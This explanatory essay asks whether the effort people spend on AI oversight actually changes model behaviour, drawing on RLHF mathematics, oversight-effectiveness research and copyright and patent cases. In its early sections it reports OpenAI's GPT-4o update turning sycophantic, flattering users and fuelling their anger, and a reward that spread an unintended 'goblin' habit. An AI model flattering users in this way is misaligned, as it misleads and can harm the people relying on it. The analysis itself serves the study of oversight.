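# Does the effort spent on human oversight show that people influence how an AI model behaves?

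## What does it mean for oversight work to influence a model?

Human oversight is the work people do to watch an AI system, judge what it produces and correct it when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Companies tend to describe oversight work in quantities, such as preference labels collected, hours of adversarial testing or outputs reviewed. These figures measure *oversight effort*, the labour, time or money that people put into labelling, testing or reviewing a system. They don't show whether the system behaves differently as a result. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, not by the hours worked.

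Oversight work comes in three kinds. People give feedback that developers use in training, for instance by choosing the better of two responses. They also *red-team* systems, before or after release, by trying to make them fail so that someone can find and fix the failures. Once a system is in use, they review its outputs or actions, with some power to stop or change them.

### Where the work enters a model's life

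To build a language model, developers and hired data workers first collect, clean and filter a large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that this can take a lot of labour. The next stage, pretraining, takes mostly computing power, and nobody grades the model's answers during it. Over weeks or months, the developer uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) until it predicts text well.

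A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which other developers made by training that base model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model already contained the fact, and the further training changed how the model presented it.

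Most human feedback goes in during that later training, or post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. People write some of these responses and other models write the rest, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty update by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI.

Then comes preference labelling. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the usual procedure, an annotator sees a query and two candidate answers and picks one. The choice is a *preference label*. It does not act on the language model directly. Developers use it to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores responses as the labellers would. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical tool for ranking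 things by paired comparison. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to query x, then

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Equal scores imply that each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead implies a chance of about 88% for the higher-scoring answer. Developers adjust the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

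Even at this step, labels that take equal effort can have unequal influence. A label pushes the gap between two scores with a strength proportional to the probability that the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice. That strength is 0.5 when the model had rated both choices equally likely, but only 0.12, about a quarter as much, when the label confirms an 88% prediction, though the annotator may have spent just as long on it.

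In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the *reference model*, the model as it was before this stage, and the strength of that penalty affects how far any amount of feedback can move the model. Lambert warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so training can optimize it too far.

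RLHF is also only one part of post-training today. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program instead of a human judge to decide which answers to reward. OpenAI describes combining reward signals from various sources and says that their relative weights shape the final behaviour. A developer could therefore collect as many human labels as last year but give them half the weight in training.

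Developers then test the model, which by itself doesn't change the weights. They run fixed sets of questions, have staff try the model by hand, red-team it if it might be dangerous, and compare it with its predecessor on a small group of users. The findings affect the system only if someone decides to retrain it, add a filter that blocks harmful outputs, or delay or cancel the release.

After release, review can affect a single output or the system that produced it. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate layers and give hospital examples. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report protects one patient but does not change the model. A system designer who notices performance drifting across many cases may retrain the model, and a compliance officer who studies patient reports may order the retraining. A count of reviewed outputs does not distinguish between correcting a report and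 retraining the model.

### Effort, influence and steering

*Influence* is the difference between what the system does with the oversight work and what it would have done without it. *Steering* is influence in the direction the overseer intended. Both definitions depend on a counterfactual, so anyone using them has to specify which work is missing and what would have replaced it. If a developer had not paid for human labels, it would probably not have released the raw base model. It might have used labels generated by another AI system, in which case the influence of the human labels is only the difference between a model trained on them and one trained on the AI labels. If two red-teamers find the same flaw, removing one person's work changes nothing, but removing both leaves the flaw in place.

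OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update shows that people can spend a lot of effort on oversight without influencing the model. In April 2025 the company changed GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in a way that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's internal experts spend significant time with each new model before launch, and some of them had said that this one felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway, because its automated evaluations looked good and the users in the small trial seemed to like it. In that respect, the experts' testing did not change the released model. It had some effect later, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update and promised to give hands-on testing more weight.

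The same update shows that a little effort can have a large effect on a model. A thumbs-up takes a ChatGPT user about a second. OpenAI had added a reward signal built from these clicks, and its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the effect came from the clicks, but the company thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

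People can also influence a model a good deal without steering it where they intend. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without those words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Yet during training, creature words increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. OpenAI later gave its coding agent, Codex, an instruction against the habit and published a command that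 removes the instruction, so anyone can compare the model's behavior with and without it, which few oversight measures allow.

Review in use has an *approval rate*, the share of all items that a reviewer lets through, and a separate *catch rate*, the share of faulty or dangerous items that the reviewer stops. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are faulty and a reviewer approves 980. The approval rate is 98%, but the catch rate is 100% if the 20 rejected items are the faulty ones and zero if they are all sound. In the second case, the reviewer still had influence by stopping 20 items, but did not steer anything if the aim was to stop faults.

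### What an overseer needs

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to discuss when a person is in a position to make the right difference. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report the group's answer in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. They write that effectiveness depends on epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. These definitions go back to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), which holds that a person oversees effectively if and only if all four are present.

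Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would do. This knowledge need not be perfect. Causal power means being able to change the system or its effects in a relevant way. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. OpenAI's expert testers were in a better position than that because the company considered their doubts, but they could not hold back the release themselves.

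A person has self-control, in this sense, if they can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Someone severely short of sleep may lack it. A healthy person whose job is watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles may also lack it, because the work is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Finally, an overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks. The paper gives the example of a racist in charge of a university admissions system who overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person may have full knowledge, power and self-control, but lacks fitting intentions.

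The admissions example also shows that a person can steer a system without overseeing it well. The racist overseer steers, because the system's decisions move in the direction the overseer intends. Causal power lets a person influence a system, and knowledge and self-control help them turn that influence into steering. Whether the steering reduces harm depends on what the person is trying to do.

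Sterz and colleagues leave words in their list such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts of power and knowledge. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not settle how much is enough in a given setting. The Dagstuhl participants were thinking mostly of people who watch a system while it runs, so applying the conditions to labellers and red-teamers extends them. The extension seems natural, because an annotator who cannot tell which of two proofs is sound lacks epistemic access, just as a radiologist who cannot read the scan does.

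### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) also bases its distinction between oversight and control on causal power. Control acts on a system's operation, either beforehand or while it runs, through built-in limits or a person who can step in. Oversight is either part of policy and governance or done after the fact, or both. Under this distinction, RLHF is control because it restricts in advance what the model will produce, while red-teaming is oversight because it identifies problems. "Oversight effort" in the ordinary, wider sense includes both.

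They mainly argue that oversight meant to prevent harm still needs control. A red-team report prevents harm only if somebody then retrains the model, adds a filter or holds back the release. They also see uses for oversight that doesn't directly correct anything. Accident reports can keep a failure from happening again, and the prospect of liability gives managers a reason to reduce risks beforehand.

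A human inspector at the end of an automated production line can count as separate oversight of the machines or as a control within a larger system that includes the inspector, depending on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, provided that management states how the supervision works. They are more critical of roles in which a person approves a decision that the process has already fixed. Such a role gives the process only "a veneer of human oversight", however many decisions the person approves.

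### What more labour can supply

A simple measure from the same paper multiplies three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose reviewers look at half of a system's outputs, recognise 60% of the faults in what they see, and get half of those fixed. The process then corrects 15% of all faults. Doubling the staff to cover every output raises this to 30%, if the new reviewers are as good as the old ones. But if reviewers cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, or nobody acts on what they find, the product is zero however many reviewers there are.

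Extra labour helps most with self-control. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to overseers' self-control, knowledge and intentions, and more staff can mean shorter shifts and a lighter load. More staff can also relieve time pressure, which limits overseers' knowledge and, in extreme cases, their causal power, as when they have only a split second to override the system. But people are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring, as Gaube and colleagues point out, and adding a second person at the same screen does little to relieve boredom.

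For epistemic access, the answer depends on why reviewers miss things. Manheim and Homewood argue that further review can make up for fallible reviewers, but not for reviewers who lack the understanding to find a given type of failure. If each of three people independently misses 30% of faults, all three together miss fewer than 3%. But if none of them could recognise a fault after an hour of study, a tenth reviewer with the same understanding will miss it too. In that case, effort is better put into expertise, training and tools that make the system easier to understand, and this may not show up in a count of hours.

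A preference label records which of two responses is better but not by how much, a limit that better-informed labellers would not remove. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses voting theory to prove that training only on such labels can leave a model significantly worse than it could have been, even with unlimited error-free labels and computing power. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and developers today rarely rely on preference labels alone, but it does mean that we can't assume enough labelling will eventually get the model right.

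Reviewers and testers get their power to influence a model mostly from the authority their organisation gives them, not from the hours they work. For example, an organisation can give a reviewer an override that works, or let a tester block a launch. If OpenAI had doubled the number of people who tried GPT-4o by hand, it might have heard more doubts, but the managers who weighed those doubts against the trial results would still have made the decision.

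Hiring more people also doesn't make their intentions fit the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely, but that design may not stop people with conflicting interests or ill will. Management can also undermine good intentions. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. Under such a target, the reviewer who reports the most items may have checked them less carefully than anyone else.

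## How does the law separate effort from creative contribution?

Intellectual property law gives people exclusive rights in what they create, and courts have long had to decide what rights hard work alone should give someone in a book, a picture or an invention. Other rules, such as data protection law and the EU's AI Act, govern AI oversight, so the comparison is only an analogy. It is useful because the judges knew that someone had worked hard but still had to find out which features of the result came from that person.

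### The telephone directory

In the early 1980s Rural Telephone Service, a phone company in north-west Kansas, published a yearly directory of its subscribers. Feist Publications was compiling a bigger directory and offered to pay 11 phone companies for their listings. Only Rural refused, and Feist used its listings anyway. Of the 46,878 entries in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fake ones that Rural had added to detect copying.

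The lower courts sided with Rural. Some American judges had long followed a doctrine called *sweat of the brow*, under which labour alone can earn copyright, so a rival who wanted to publish the same facts had to collect them independently. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court rejected the doctrine. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that copyright belongs to authors, that an author is someone who originates something, and that nobody originates a fact. The names, towns and numbers existed before Rural printed them. O'Connor added that copyright is meant to promote knowledge, and it does that badly if each compiler has to repeat the last one's work.

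A compiler can still own a selection or arrangement of facts that shows at least minimal creativity. Rural had listed everyone in its area alphabetically, which the Court considered practically inevitable. Even the selection was arguably not Rural's own, because the state required it to publish the listings. The Court accepted that Rural had worked hard enough to make the directory useful.

Courts have applied the same reasoning to skilled work. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), technicians spent 80 to 100 hours on each digital car model, adjusting the lines by hand until they matched the real vehicle. A federal appeals court denied copyright in the models because Toyota's designers had already decided the shape of the cars. More work would have made the models closer copies, with even less in them that came from the technicians.

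### A separate right for investment

A 1996 EU directive provides two rights for databases. Copyright protects a database if the selection or arrangement of its contents is the author's own intellectual creation. A separate *database right*, which lasts 15 years, protects a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, even if the result is not creative.

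*Football Dataco v. Yahoo* (case C-604/10, decided in 2012) concerned copyright in the fixture lists of the English and Scottish football leagues. Planners had put a lot of skill and labour into deciding who would play whom and when, while balancing each club's home and away games. The Court of Justice of the EU held that this skill and labour could not by themselves justify copyright in the lists. Copyright in a database depends on creative choices in selecting or arranging data, but the planners had used their skill to create the data, including the match dates.

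The British Horseracing Board relied on the database right instead. It spent about £4 million a year on a database of races, horses and jockeys, and it sued the bookmaker William Hill for using some of the data on a betting website. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (C-203/02, 2004), the Court of Justice ruled that investment in "obtaining" data means the cost of finding and collecting data that already exist. The Board drew up the lists of runners itself, so the cost of doing so did not count. The cost of the checks it made while drawing them up did not count either, because investment in verification covers only checks made after the data have been created.

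So the Board could not rely on its total spending, even under a right designed to reward spending. Similarly, a reader of an AI developer's oversight budget might want to know how much was spent on writing test questions and how much on checking the answers. Rewarding investment also does not necessarily produce more of what the investment is for. When the European Commission evaluated the database right in 2005, it found its effect on database production unproven.

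### Conception in patent law

American patent law makes a person an inventor for *conceiving* an invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Building and testing it, called reduction to practice, does not by itself make anyone an inventor. A federal appeals court applied this rule to the HIV drug AZT in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994). The company's scientists had the idea of using AZT against the virus, and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health then tested it against the virus in human cells. Generic drug makers argued that the government scientists were co-inventors because nobody had known that the drug would work. The court disagreed for five of the six patents, because the company's scientists had a specific treatment in mind and the tests confirmed that it worked.

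The court distinguished a specific solution from a general goal or research plan, which is not enough for conception. But conception sometimes depends on experimental work. A researcher looking for a gene may be unable to describe it until an experiment isolates it. In that case, courts have held that conception does not occur until the experiment succeeds.

The US Patent and Trademark Office now applies the ordinary rule to inventions made with AI. In November 2025 it replaced its 2024 guidance, which had used a test for joint inventors based on whether a person contributed significantly. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or software, and examiners ask whether a natural person conceived the invention. Under this standard, someone who only asks an AI system for a molecule to treat a disease has probably not conceived the molecule it proposes, however many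 times they ask. They would have a much better claim to the molecule if they had specified it themselves and had the system work out how to make it.

### Prompts and control

In copyright, American courts first heard the case of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who claimed no creative part in a picture he applied to register. He named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an author must be human (Millett, 2025). It expressly left open how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

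In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. One of its examples is a long prompt for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The resulting image had the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" that the prompt also requested. The image generator supplied the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, which the prompt had left open. It also gave the cat an unrequested human hand to hold the newspaper.

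In the Copyright Office's view, revising and resubmitting prompts doesn't add to a user's creative contribution. The Office compared it to rolling dice again, which gives the user more outcomes to choose from but no more control over each one.

In the other example, the artist Kris Kashtanova sketched a masked face with roses by hand and gave the sketch to an image generator with a short prompt. The generator added realistic texture, depth and lighting, but the outline of the mask, the position of the facial features and the arrangement of the stems and leaves visibly came from the sketch. The Office registered the work and limited the claim to the human expression still visible in it.

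Kashtanova got credit for features of a single sketch but not for the pictures in an earlier work, the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, which they said had taken "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The Office left the individual pictures out of the registration and kept the text, together with the selection and arrangement of words and pictures on each page.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

The best-known dispute over this reasoning is before a federal court in Colorado. In 2022 Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a scene he generated with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and then edited. Allen estimates that he spent about 110 hours on it. When he applied to register the image that September, he named himself as the sole author and did not mention AI. An examiner learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked how he had made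 the image.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's main brief in the case, recounts Allen's answer. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four candidate images. He chose one, had the program generate four variations on it, and picked one of those to keep. He then increased its resolution and corrected flaws in Photoshop. He would not disclose the wording of his prompts because, his side explained, doing so "could have the effect of explaining a magic trick". He did tell the examiner that they covered the picture's subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and style.

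The Office accepted that Allen had added some creative work in editing and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed what Midjourney had generated. He declined, lost two requests for reconsideration, and sued in September 2024.

Allen's main argument is a comparison with photography. A photographer presses a button and a machine records the scene, sometimes with results nobody planned, yet photographers have owned copyright in the United States since the nineteenth century. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), a commentary by copyright lawyers, Allen accuses the Office of a double standard, demanding precise control from AI users but never from anyone else. He also argued that the picture was plainly original, noting in his motion that it "literally won a state art competition", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office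 Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025).

The U.S. Copyright Office replied that it had asked who originated the picture and had never called it unoriginal. On cameras, it cited *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait photograph of Oscar Wilde. The Court relied on what the photographer did before taking the photograph. He posed Wilde, chose and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted. Anyone could match those decisions to things visible in the photograph. In the Office's view, nothing in Allen's description of his prompting was comparable.

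The government also cited examples of other people's prompts. A request for a "white bunny with low ears" that was "happy" produced four rabbits, but several had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. Twelve images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" all showed a green ceramic pitcher shaped like an owl, but the exact shape, shade of green and eye colour varied widely. Midjourney itself warned in its documentation that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, so a prompt can influence an image without steering it towards what the user wants.

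The Office argued that the 624 prompts counted against Allen, because a person who controls the result doesn't need hundreds of attempts to reach an acceptable one. It added in a footnote that nothing in the record indicated that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last. Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. The Office expressly excluded from its argument newer models, released from early 2025, that let users revise an image step by step in plain English. With those models, 624 prompts could be revisions to one image, which would be different evidence from 624 fresh attempts.

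But the footnote overlooks that earlier prompts could have influenced the last one through Allen himself, if he learned from each failure which words worked. Rewording a prompt 600 times in response to the results is more than rolling dice. A log of his prompts and outputs would show whether he did this and which features of the final image he had come to control, but he chose to withhold it. The government therefore had to argue from other people's rabbit and pitcher examples, which can't establish what Allen's own prompts achieved.

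The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's note *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Even if Allen wins, he might not become the legal author of the whole image. He sued under the statute that governs federal agencies, so the judge has to decide whether the Office acted arbitrarily or contrary to law, and could send the application back for the Office to reconsider.

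### The case for crediting the user

Allen is right that authors don't normally determine everything in their work. A street photographer, for example, doesn't choose who walks into the frame. The U.S. Copyright Office answered that photographers don't own everything in the frame either. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), an appeals court held that a photographer's copyright in a picture of a father carrying his daughter did not extend to their piggyback pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The Office's answer is fair if someone claims a whole image, but it is weaker against Allen's other, more modest claim that at least some of the picture reflected his creative decisions. To that, the Office replied that his instructions about tone, colour and composition were ideas, which copyright does not cover however well a machine carries them out.

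Ankit Sahni may have a stronger case. He took a photograph of a sunset over a building and had AI software render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused registration several times because the software had generated the expressive elements, and his side sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates points out that Sahni's photograph is perceptible in the final image, so it is unclear what the Office would have him disclaim. His choice of style is also perceptible, but choosing Van Gogh's style gave him much less control over the image than deciding where each stroke goes would have.

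Chinese courts have been more willing to credit users. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court upheld copyright in a picture of a young woman that a user named Li had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Li had chosen a long list of terms for what the picture should and should not contain, set the technical parameters, and adjusted both after looking at the results. The court found that the prompts reflected his choices about the woman and how to present her, and that the parameters reflected his choices about layout and composition. Li also re-created the process for the court and showed that changing individual prompts or parameters produced different pictures. In 2025 a court in Changshu, near Shanghai, upheld copyright in an image of a heart-shaped balloon sculpture. The user had revised the prompts and then edited the resulting image.

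These courts required more than effort. In 2025, another court in the same region, in Zhangjiagang, rejected a designer's claim to images of a butterfly-shaped chair. The designer had no original record of the process and could not reproduce the images, and the court was not persuaded that the images reflected the designer's own creative choices. The Chinese and American authorities disagree about how much control is enough, and about whether choosing a subject, mood and settings already counts as expression, but both look for a link between what the person chose and what appears in the work.

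Li's demonstration is better evidence of influence than anything in the Allen record, because Li varied the input and observed the output. But changing a single random number can also produce a different picture, and nobody would call that a creative choice. To show that he steered the output, Li would need to show that the picture changed in the way he intended.

### Determining a feature and working towards it

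All these decisions depend on whether the person determined the feature in question or only worked towards it. Rural worked to collect phone numbers, which were already facts. The Meshwerks technicians worked towards a shape that Toyota had determined. Wilde's photographer determined the pose, although the camera recorded it, and the AZT scientists determined the treatment, although others tested it. The part of the EU's database law that protects investment is the exception, because it rewards the work itself once a court has established what the work was for.

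A person can determine a feature of a work even when somebody else does nearly all the labour. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled a set of maps and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them. The appeals court held that he could be the author of the resulting map because the printers only carried out his instructions and did not change the substance. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman who told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data was not an author of the program. Neither of them did the technical work, but Andrien's instructions left the printers little to decide, while the programmers still had to decide how to write the code.

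The number of prompts a person writes doesn't show how much they shaped the result. Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reports on a dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that resembles a cartoon stick and that its maker produced with seven prompts. If each of the seven had determined a visible feature, they would support a stronger claim than 624 prompts that determined none. Without the prompts and the resulting images, we can't tell much from either number.

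Someone can check what an instruction contributed to outputs like the owl pitchers by generating many from the same instruction and seeing which features stay constant. Features that vary, such as eye colour, did not come from the instruction. A constant feature may have come from it, or the system may produce that feature anyway, so the next step is to change or remove the instruction and see whether the feature goes away. The green glaze presumably would if the prompt no longer said "celadon", but a glossy, well-lit finish might remain.

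The same procedure works for a model's behaviour if the overseer names the behaviour first. A developer might report that its staff spent 10,000 hours making a model more honest about its mistakes. By analogy with the copyright cases, those hours are evidence that the staff worked towards honesty, but to show that they determined how honest the model is, the developer would have to compare how often it admits mistakes with and without their work.

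### Where the comparison with oversight fails

Authorship concerns the expression in a particular work, and an overseer usually doesn't care about expression. The person who typed "celadon owl pitcher" got a celadon owl pitcher all twelve times. That doesn't make them an author, because the subject of a picture is an idea, which copyright doesn't protect, but the same result would be a complete success in oversight. Someone who gets a model to stop explaining how to make nerve agents has steered it, even though the model writes every refusal itself and phrases each one differently. An overseer can therefore have all the influence they wanted while contributing none of the expression that copyright requires for authorship.

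For the same reason, general goals count for more in oversight than in law. "Don't help people make weapons" is too general to be an invention and too abstract to be expression, but it may greatly change how a model behaves when given as an instruction to the people who train it.

Copyright law also gives little credit to someone who only picks a finished item. Allen conceded that choosing a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner. But human reviewers mostly accept or reject outputs, and this can steer results very effectively. Suppose a feature turns up by chance in one output in a hundred. A person who rejects every output without it has a 95% chance of getting it within 300 tries, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the person requires two such features that occur independently, the chance drops to about 3%. Selection therefore works well for controlling one or two features, but not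 the hundreds of details in a picture. An overseer who wants to keep one kind of fault out of a system's outputs has an easier task, as long as they can recognise the fault.

Rejecting an output can also have different effects. According to the Office, Midjourney worked just as before when Allen turned down an image, and his next attempt started afresh. A preference label is used in training, so choosing between two finished answers can change the model's later answers. The dice comparison therefore fits a reviewer who discards a bad output and asks for another, but not RLHF, where the choices can change the odds of each output.

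Judges also have a reason to be strict that doesn't apply to oversight. Copyright lets its owner stop other people from copying, so if Rural had won, it could have charged its rivals for using plain facts. Crediting someone with influence over a model gives them no such right and takes nothing away from anyone else, since two annotators, a policy writer and an engineer may all have affected the same behaviour.

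Copyright may cover a change made by accident, which the definition of steering excludes. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings made from old paintings, an appeals court remarked that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder might change the picture by accident, then adopt the change and own it. The remark was not part of the court's ruling, and the U.S. Copyright Office maintains that it covers only accidents in a person's own work. If a training run happens to make a model more cautious and its developer decides to keep the change, the developer has influenced what it releases. But it did not steer the training run towards caution, and it has no evidence that it could produce the same change again.

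## Does more human feedback change a model more?

More preference labels usually improve a model, but each extra batch tends to improve it less than the one before. Developers can also get very different models from the same labels by changing how they train on them. A label count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training method, how accurate the labellers were and which responses they compared.

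### The same labels with a different setting

In the Bradley-Terry model, labels determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, because adding ten points to both scores would leave the predicted choices unchanged. So a labeller who picks the better of two dangerous answers can't use that label to record that both are dangerous.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal of RLHF as maximising

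E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily training penalises the difference. If training worked perfectly, the new model would give each response y the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

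where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is proportional to the old one times a factor that grows with the reward, and a smaller β makes that factor grow faster.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain response 1% of the time, and that response scores two points higher than every alternative. The developer can make the response more likely by lowering β, without changing the labels. At β = 1, its weight is 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074, against 0.99 for everything else, so its probability rises to about 7%. At β = 0.5, the weight is 0.01 × e⁴ ≈ 0.55 and the probability is about 36%. At β = 0.25, the probability is 97%.

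The effect also depends on how often the reference model already gave the response. If it did so once in a million times, the same two-point lead at β = 0.5 would raise that to about 55 times in a million. Users would still hardly ever see the response, even if labellers preferred it just as strongly.

Extra labels make the estimated lead more precise, but not necessarily larger. With 100 labels on a pair whose true lead is two points, sampling error alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.6 points, and at β = 1 the trained probability could then be from 4% to 12%. With 10,000 labels, it would almost certainly be close to 7%. The additional 9,900 labels make the result more reliable, but if the first estimate was too high, they would reduce the change in the model.

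### How much information a label carries

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If either response is equally likely to be the better one, a label from someone who is right with probability q carries

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. That comes to about 0.19 bits for a labeller who is right 75% of the time and 0.53 for one who is right 90% of the time. A developer would need at least 2,800 labels from the first person to get as much information as 1,000 from the second. Someone who flips a coin provides none, however many hours they work.

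A labeller who is wrong 90% of the time also provides 0.53 bits per label, because a developer who knew the error rate could reverse every choice. But developers normally train reward models as if the choices were correct, so this labeller would push the model in the wrong direction. If they were trying to pick the better response, they would have a lot of influence on the model without steering it.

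Labels on the same pair of responses overlap in the information they provide. If two people who are each right 75% of the time judge the same pair, the first label provides about 0.19 bits and the second adds about 0.14. Predictable choices, which change the reward model less, also provide less information. If the developer is already 95% sure which response is better, a label from someone who is right 90% of the time provides only about 0.12 bits.

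Developers can't easily observe label accuracy, so they often measure how much labellers agree. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found 82% agreement between crowd workers comparing responses from different models, with half a point awarded when only one of the two called a tie. Two labellers who are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently would also agree 82% of the time. But people who share a mistaken preference, such as favouring a confident tone, agree as well, so high agreement doesn't guarantee accurate labels.

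### Choosing what to compare

Some comparisons are much more informative than others, so a developer might need far fewer labels if it could pick the right ones. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They used a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models, with no previous RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts and compared four ways of collecting choices, taking one choice per prompt in batches of 64.

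| Method | Which responses the labeller compares | When the model learns from the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline RLHF | Two from the starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from the most recently trained model | After every 400 batches, starting again from the original model |
| Online RLHF | A random two out of 16 from the current model | After every batch |
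| Information-directed exploration | The two out of 16 whose comparison is the most uncertain | After every batch |

To find the pair of responses with the most uncertain comparison, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model. Each network predicts which response the labeller would choose, and the algorithm picks the pair on which the predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because choosing between them would show at most a preference in wording. For the most informative pair, "positive" and "Neutral.", the labeller has to decide which answer is correct.

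The researchers also added a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each training signal in the online methods. Earlier versions of online RLHF had improved for a while and then collapsed, and the nudge prevented this.

Information-directed exploration did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as offline RLHF did with 200,000. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction in labels, because online and periodic RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF. Some of the reduction came from collecting labels on the model's current responses instead of responses it had given before training began. The two models improved by about the same amount, although someone comparing only their label counts would expect the offline model to have changed far more.

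A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, made all the choices in the experiment in place of human labellers. It had been trained on real human feedback. It also judged the results, by comparing the trained model's responses with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The experiment measured how efficiently Gemma learned the preferences of this simulated labeller. The simulator makes random errors, but not the errors people make when they get tired or misread a question. People might also find the most informative pairs harder to judge. If their accuracy fell from 90% to 75% on those pairs, each label would provide nearly two-thirds less information, which could cancel much of the benefit of choosing the pairs carefully.

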